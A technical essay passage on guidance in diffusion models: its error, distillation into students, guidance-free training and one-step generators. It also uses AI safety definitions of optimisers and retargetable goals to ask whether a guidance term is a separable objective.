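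A guidance term can also be accurate and still push towards the wrong actions. Ajay and colleagues trained planners to push a block to a target in a simulator that sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one. With no random actions, Decision Diffuser succeeded 84.7% of the time and Diffuser 72.4%. With 15% random actions, the rates were 41.3% and 41.6%. Random actions make the task harder for any method, but planners guided towards a high return have an extra problem. Some recorded runs earned their return by luck, and even an exact guidance term would push towards the actions in those runs.

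The clearest example of guidance making a good generator worse is a robot-arm policy that Yu and colleagues trained to stack cubes. It succeeded every time without added constraints, but only 12% of the time with two new obstacles and plain guidance, and 9% when they also added a reward for smooth movement. Some guided movements spun erratically or followed tangled paths. The obstacles make the task harder, but the same policy with the learned correction reached 72% and 61% in these two settings, so most of the loss came from the guidance term.

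Yu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of plain guidance that has three parts. The first comes from ignoring how guidance changes the pairing between starting noise and finished plans, and the second from applying the reward to the expected clean plan. The third grows with the number of rewards and with the angle between their gradients. It is zero when all the gradients point the same way, and with two rewards it is largest when the gradients point in opposite directions.

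When a robot is between two obstacles, the gradient from one pushes its path right and the gradient from the other pushes it left, so they can cancel and leave the path where it was. Using the expected clean plan can make this worse, because the average of a path around the left of an obstacle and a path around the right runs straight through it. An exact guidance term would compare complete paths under all the rewards together.

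The correction network learns to predict the final reward from partly generated plans, and the sampler uses it mainly where the gradients conflict. It adds about 10% to the time needed to generate an action for the stacking robot. The generator stays fixed when the goal changes, but the correction network has to learn each new set of rewards, which took about ten minutes for the maze planner.

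## Is a guidance term a separate objective?

The maze planner kept the same generator when its goals changed. AI safety researchers ask whether trained systems in general hold their goals in a part that we could remove, read or replace. Three of their accounts are precise enough to apply to a guided sampler.

### Three accounts of a replaceable goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. The definition depends on the system's internal structure, and Hubinger described it as very mechanistic on the podcast AXRP (2021). A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it runs no optimisation algorithm; its designer did the searching.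 The paper distinguishes the objective inside a system from its *behavioural objective*, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. To be an optimiser in the paper's sense, a guided sampler would need a function that scores images and a procedure that searches for images with high scores.

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes making AI systems safe by replacing their goals. The post assumes that a trained system has learned a general-purpose search process and an internal concept of, for example, what its users intend. Someone who could read the network's internals would find both and point the search at the concept, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. A guided sampler would fit this account if the same denoising procedure worked with any target.

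*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that moves from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system doesn't need an internal objective. For example, a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent still reaches the answer if we overwrite its current estimate while it runs. A ball rolling in a valley also qualifies, but a satellite doesn't, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a push. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change gives it a new target. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because the vase's destination is stored in a few memory registers, but the ball is not. To count as an optimising system, a guided sampler would have to reach its target from almost any starting noise and recover from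 disturbances. To be retargetable as well, it would have to move towards a new target after a small edit.

### Four tests

These requirements lead to four tests of a guidance term: whether we can remove the target, read it as a scalar score that ranks outputs, replace it without retraining, and move it to a different generator without changing its meaning.

With classifier guidance, we can remove the target by setting the scale to zero or deleting the classifier, and the generator then samples as it did before. With classifier-free guidance, setting γ to 0 removes the target's influence by canceling the conditional prediction, but there is no separate component to delete. What the network has learned about how a horse looks is stored in the same weights that denoise everything else, so removing or inspecting it would mean working on the generator itself.

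A classifier also ranks images, because it assigns each one a number, which anyone can compute for a finished image. The ranking may differ from what people mean by a label, as the unconvincing corgis showed, and guided samples generally don't follow the tilted distribution that the ranking defines. Classifier-free guidance never computes such a number. It uses the difference between two trained predictions, which need not be the gradient of any scalar, and line integrals of that difference can give cyclic preferences. We can estimate a ranking by adding up denoising errors over many noise levels, or train another network whose gradient comes close to the difference, but the sampler uses neither. A scalar obtained in either way is closer to a behavioural objective than to one that the system represents explicitly. It would also mix the condition with whatever part of the guidance corrects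 the generator's errors.

How easily we can replace the target depends on how different the new one is. Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier covers 1,000 classes, so we can switch between them by changing the label. A target outside those classes needs another classifier, though the generator stays the same. Scoring the expected clean sample avoids training another classifier but biases the guidance. Lai and colleagues treat classifier guidance as a special case of such surrogate guidance, with a learned classifier as the surrogate.

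With classifier-free guidance, a user can change the target by typing a new prompt. By Flint's measure this makes it highly retargetable, since a few words redirect a network with billions of parameters. To redirect classifier guidance, someone has to replace a classifier with 54 million parameters, which is a much larger change. But classifier guidance can be used for any target that someone can score, while a prompt only works for the kinds of condition used in training.

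In both methods, the correct guidance term at a noisy sample depends on the generator, even when the reward on clean images, such as brightness, stays the same. For the reward −x_0², for example, the term changed when the variance of the data rose.

The classifier-free term consists of the generator's own two predictions, so it has no meaning apart from that generator. Even the best guidance weight depends on the generator and how it is sampled. In *Improved Mean Flows*, Geng, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained ImageNet generators that take the weight as an input, which let them look for the best weight under many settings. The best weight was generally smaller for stronger settings, such as longer training or more sampling steps. This fits the evidence that part of the term corrects the generator's errors, since a better generator has fewer errors to correct.

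| Test | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Can we remove the target? | Yes, by removing the classifier | We can switch off its influence, but the knowledge stays in the generator |
| Can we read it as a scalar ranking? | Yes | Only approximately, with extra computation |
| Can we replace it without retraining? | The generator stays the same, but a new target often needs a new guide | Yes, for the kinds of condition used in training |
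| Does it keep its meaning with another generator? | The score for clean images does, but the push doesn't | No |

Classifier guidance therefore has an objective that can be separated from the diffusion model and swapped with some effort. In classifier-free guidance, the objective can be swapped within limits but can't be separated from the model.

### Changing the goal may not be enough

The difference between the reward for a clean image and the push on a noisy one also comes up in the comments on Wentworth's post. One commenter used the example of A* search, which finds routes using a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far each partial route is from the destination. Changing the destination also requires changing the heuristic. Another commenter pointed to the chess program Stockfish, whose heuristics estimate whether a move is likely to win the game. They would be no use to a program whose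 goal was to have as many pawns as possible.

Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics automatically by ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which works as a heuristic for any destination. On this view, heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal.

In guided diffusion, the value function acts like the A* heuristic, estimating from a partly denoised sample how the finished one will score. It depends on the goal, so a new reward needs a new value function, as the commenters would expect. The generator is closer to Wentworth's general-purpose knowledge, because it models what images or plans look like and can be used for any goal. Scoring the expected clean sample gives an approximate value function for any reward without training one, much as ignoring the walls gives an A* heuristic.

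Straight-line distance never overestimates the length of the real route, so A* still finds the shortest path when it uses that distance as its heuristic. Scoring the expected clean sample has no such guarantee and can push the average sample past the reward's peak.

### Does a guided sampler search?

An ordinary guided sampler works on a single partly denoised image for a set number of steps. It doesn't compare candidates, return to an earlier step or check at the end whether the image matches the target. At γ = 1 with exact scores, it samples from the whole conditional distribution rather than favoring the best match. Guidance by Doob's h-transform gives the same distribution of results as running an unguided generator many times and discarding the failed runs, but it is faster.

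The generator also determines most of the result. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that if a system considers ten plans and picks the best, how it came up with those ten matters most. Guidance likewise depends on what the generator can produce, as the hardest puzzle in the planning experiments showed.

But a search can follow a slope instead of comparing a list of candidates. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers, and one such algorithm, gradient descent, adjusts a single set of network weights by following the local slope. They also describe Universal Planning Networks, which plan by gradient descent, as having optimisation built in. A sampler with a classifier does something similar when it moves the sample along the slope of the classifier's score, though it also follows the generator's score and may add noise.

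The exact guidance term contains a comparison of candidates, because it averages over all the clean images that could still result. Training a noise-level guide therefore does in advance some of the work that a search would do at run time. Other samplers compare candidates explicitly, by reweighting a batch of particles or keeping the best of many plans, which is search by any ordinary definition.

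Flint contrasts the account of optimising systems with an older one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who measures optimisation by how unlikely an equally good outcome would be without it. We can calculate this for a guided sampler because the generator also runs without guidance. If the unguided generator draws from 1,000 equally common classes, one run in 1,000 gives the wanted class. A guided sampler that always produces that class narrows the possibilities by a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings.

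Flint's criterion requires the sampler to recover from disturbances. Suppose the data are again at −1 and +1, the condition is "right", and the sample is moved to −1 when the noise variance has fallen to 0.1. Without guidance, the probability-flow ODE leaves it there. With exact scores and γ = 1, its distance from +1 shrinks in proportion to the standard deviation of the noise, so it still ends at +1. Trained generators probably recover less well, because the prompt has little effect on them at low noise. They would have many steps to correct an early disturbance, but a late one would stay in the image. The program that computes the square root of two can recover from a disturbance at any point in its run, because it keeps running until it converges.

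By Flint's definition, both kinds of guided sampler are therefore optimising systems, at least while the noise is high. Hubinger and colleagues' definition separates them. Classifier guidance runs code that differentiates whatever scoring function we give it. Classifier-free guidance subtracts one prediction from another without evaluating a scoring function, even if the result happens to equal the gradient of one. *Searching for Search* (2022) observes that we don't have a clear idea of what "search" means and that the usual examples cover only some of the possible algorithms, which makes the word harder to apply than the four tests.

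### Distilling guidance into one network

So far the sampler has computed the guidance term at every step. *Guidance distillation* trains a second network, the student, to produce the guided prediction directly. Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2022), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, did this in two stages:

1. Copy the teacher's conditional model and give it the guidance weight as an extra input. Draw noisy images, noise levels and weights at random, and train the student to match the teacher's combined prediction.
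2. Train a new student to cover two of the previous student's sampling steps in one. Repeat this, halving the number of steps each time.

The table gives FIDs on 64 × 64-pixel ImageNet images. The teacher used 1,024 steps with two network passes per step, and the students used eight passes in total. One student learned all guidance weights from γ = 1 to γ = 5, and each of the others learned a single weight.

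| γ | Teacher, 2,048 passes | One student for all weights, 8 passes | A student for each weight, 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.79 | 3.39 |
| 1.3 | 2.36 | 2.05 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 9.84 | 9.33 | 9.69 |
| 5 | 23.94 | 26.62 | 27.67 |

Like the teacher's, the student's FID worsened at large guidance weights, so the student learned guidance along with its side effects. Its images are much like the teacher's, but it does not compute an unconditional prediction or the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions.

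The guidance term can still be recovered after the first stage. The teacher's guided prediction changes linearly with γ, so subtracting a perfect student's output at γ = 1 from its output at γ = 2 gives the guidance term. In the example at x = 0 with noise variance 1, the expected clean sample is 1 at γ = 1 and 2 at γ = 2, and extending the line to γ = 0 gives 0, the correct unconditional value. The term can't be recovered this way from a student trained at a single weight.

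Merging the steps breaks the linear relation. In the earlier example, conditional data are distributed as N(0, 1) and unconditional data as N(0, 2). A perfect one-step student would send starting noise one standard deviation from the centre to 1 at γ = 1 and to 0.71 at γ = 2. The straight line through these values reaches 1.29 at γ = 0, but the real unconditional sampler ends at 1.41. Each of the student's outputs combines the effect of guidance over the whole run, so there is no longer a single guidance term to subtract.

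### Training without a teacher

Distillation needs a finished model to copy, but other methods build guidance into the original training. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, rearranged the guidance formula so that the ordinary conditional prediction is a mixture:

ε̂_c = β · ε̂_guided + (1 − β) · ε̂_∅, with β = 1/γ

The left-hand side can be learned from the training images, because ordinary training already teaches a network to predict the noise given the condition. In *Guidance-Free Training*, the network outputs ε̂_guided, and the loss compares the mixture with the true noise. In the example at x = 0 with the condition "right", the true noise is −1 and the unconditional prediction is 0. With β = 1/3, the mixture is correct only if the network outputs −3, which is the guided prediction at γ = 3. The network takes β as an input, so the user can still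 choose the weight.

This makes each training update take about 19% longer and lets the sampler run one pass per step. Fine-tuning the image generator DiT-XL this way for 2% of its original training length gave an FID of 1.99, compared with 2.11 for ordinary guidance. With β = 1, the same network still gives plain conditional and unconditional predictions, so running it twice is enough to recover the guidance term.

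*Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (Tang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the training target. It adds w times the network's own guidance difference to the noise the network is trained to predict. This difference grows as the network learns the guided prediction, and training settles at a guidance scale of γ = 1/(1 − w). For w = 0.5 this gives γ = 2, although the tilted distribution used to derive the loss corresponds to γ = 1.5. On 256 × 256 ImageNet images, a SiT-XL/2 model trained this way reached an FID of 1.34 with one pass per step, compared with 2.06 for ordinary guidance with two. Recall was also higher, at 0.65 compared with 0.59. The trained network can no longer serve as the plain conditional generator unless it takes w as an input, which the paper offers as an option.

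Training can even use guidance that no sampler could compute. Hur, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCALE* that methods that imitate classifier-free guidance inherit its faults. In their two-dimensional test, such methods pushed samples away from the class boundaries and off the data, as ordinary guidance does. SCALE adds a second contrast, between the network's prediction for a noisy real image and its prediction for an image it generated. Real images are available only during training, so a sampler can't compute this contrast as a separate term. It can only set the contrast's strength, through an input to the network.

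### Which controls survive?

Some models turn noise into a finished image in one pass. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) trains a network to predict the average velocity over an interval of the noise range, so a single prediction can cover the whole range. The velocity it learns already includes guidance, at a weight chosen before training. Geng and colleagues later made the weight an input again and reduced the one-pass FID on ImageNet to 1.72, half that of the original method.

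Meng and Cao (2026), in *Guidance Is a Field, Not a Scalar*, trained a whole guidance schedule into a one-pass video model. An average over noise levels can include a different weight at each level, so the schedule fits into the same training target. In their model, guidance is strongest at middle noise levels and also varies between image regions and video frames. They prove that a perfect network would output exactly the endpoint of the guided ODE, without the error from finite steps. But the schedule is fixed during training, so users can't adjust it as they can with a many-step sampler.

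| Model | Weight | Schedule over noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier-free guidance | any value | any |
| Student or Guidance-Free Training with the weight as an input, many steps | trained range | a new weight at each step |
| Original one-step Mean Flows | set before training | none |
| Geng and colleagues' one-step model | trained range | where guidance starts and stops |
| Meng and Cao's one-step model | set during training | set during training |

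Commercial models differ in the same way. Black Forest Labs (2024) distilled the open version of its image generator, FLUX.1 [dev], directly from the stronger FLUX.1 [pro]. The sample code in the model card for *FLUX.1 dev* still passes a guidance weight of 3.5, so that control remains after distillation. Distilled models often lose support for negative prompts, because subtracting an unwanted prompt requires a second prediction. The newer FLUX.2 doesn't support them, according to the company's help page *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?*, which advises users to describe an "empty street, deserted scene" instead of asking for no people.

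Running a few-step model twice, once with each prompt, and subtracting the results doesn't restore the control. Guo and Du (2025) tried this in *VSF* on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with four steps and a weight of 2.8. The prompt was for a Canadian winter landscape, and the negative prompt was "lake". The image still contained a lake, and its colours were badly oversaturated. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) explains that subtraction works poorly when the predictions for the two prompts are very different, as they can be with few steps.

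Guo and Du's solution works in the network's attention layers, where each part of the image takes in information from the words of the prompt. They add the negative prompt's words but reverse the sign of the information they contribute. An image region that responds strongly to "lake" is then pushed strongly away from it. On 200 difficult pairs of prompts, the method scored between 0.420 and 0.545 for leaving out the unwanted element, depending on its settings. Earlier methods for few-step models scored 0.320 to 0.380, and ordinary guidance on a many-step model scored 0.300. The method restores the user's control over what to leave out, but it depends on the generator's internal design and is no longer a term added to the generator's output.

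Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal structure, so two systems can have the same outputs even if only one is an optimiser. A classifier-guided sampler and a one-step network trained to copy it could be such a pair. Flint's definition gives a similar result, since it does not count a network that identifies faces in a single evaluation as an optimising system. The one-step network can still accept a new label or prompt, though, so a system's target can remain replaceable after the optimisation process is gone.

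There are fewer ways to apply an outside reward to a one-step generator, because it has no partly denoised samples to guide. Without retraining, one can add an objective only by choosing a better starting noise or ranking finished outputs. Ranking works with any generator because it uses only the finished samples.
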